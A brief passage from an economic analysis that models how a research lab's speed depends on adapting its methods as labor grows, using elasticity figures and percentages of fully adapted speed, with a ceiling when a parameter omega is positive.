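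A lab can benefit from adjusting its methods even if the adjustment is incomplete. Suppose the short-run σ is 0.71 and the menu of methods is wide enough to raise the long-run σ to one. If labor grows tenfold in the time it takes to change methods, the lab always uses methods suited to a tenth of its current labor. It still works at 77% of the speed it would reach with fully adapted methods, and its speed keeps rising without a ceiling. If labor grows a hundredfold in that time, it works at 39% of that speed. If the menu has a positive ω, there is a ceiling even with instant adjustment, and faster researchers only reach it sooner.
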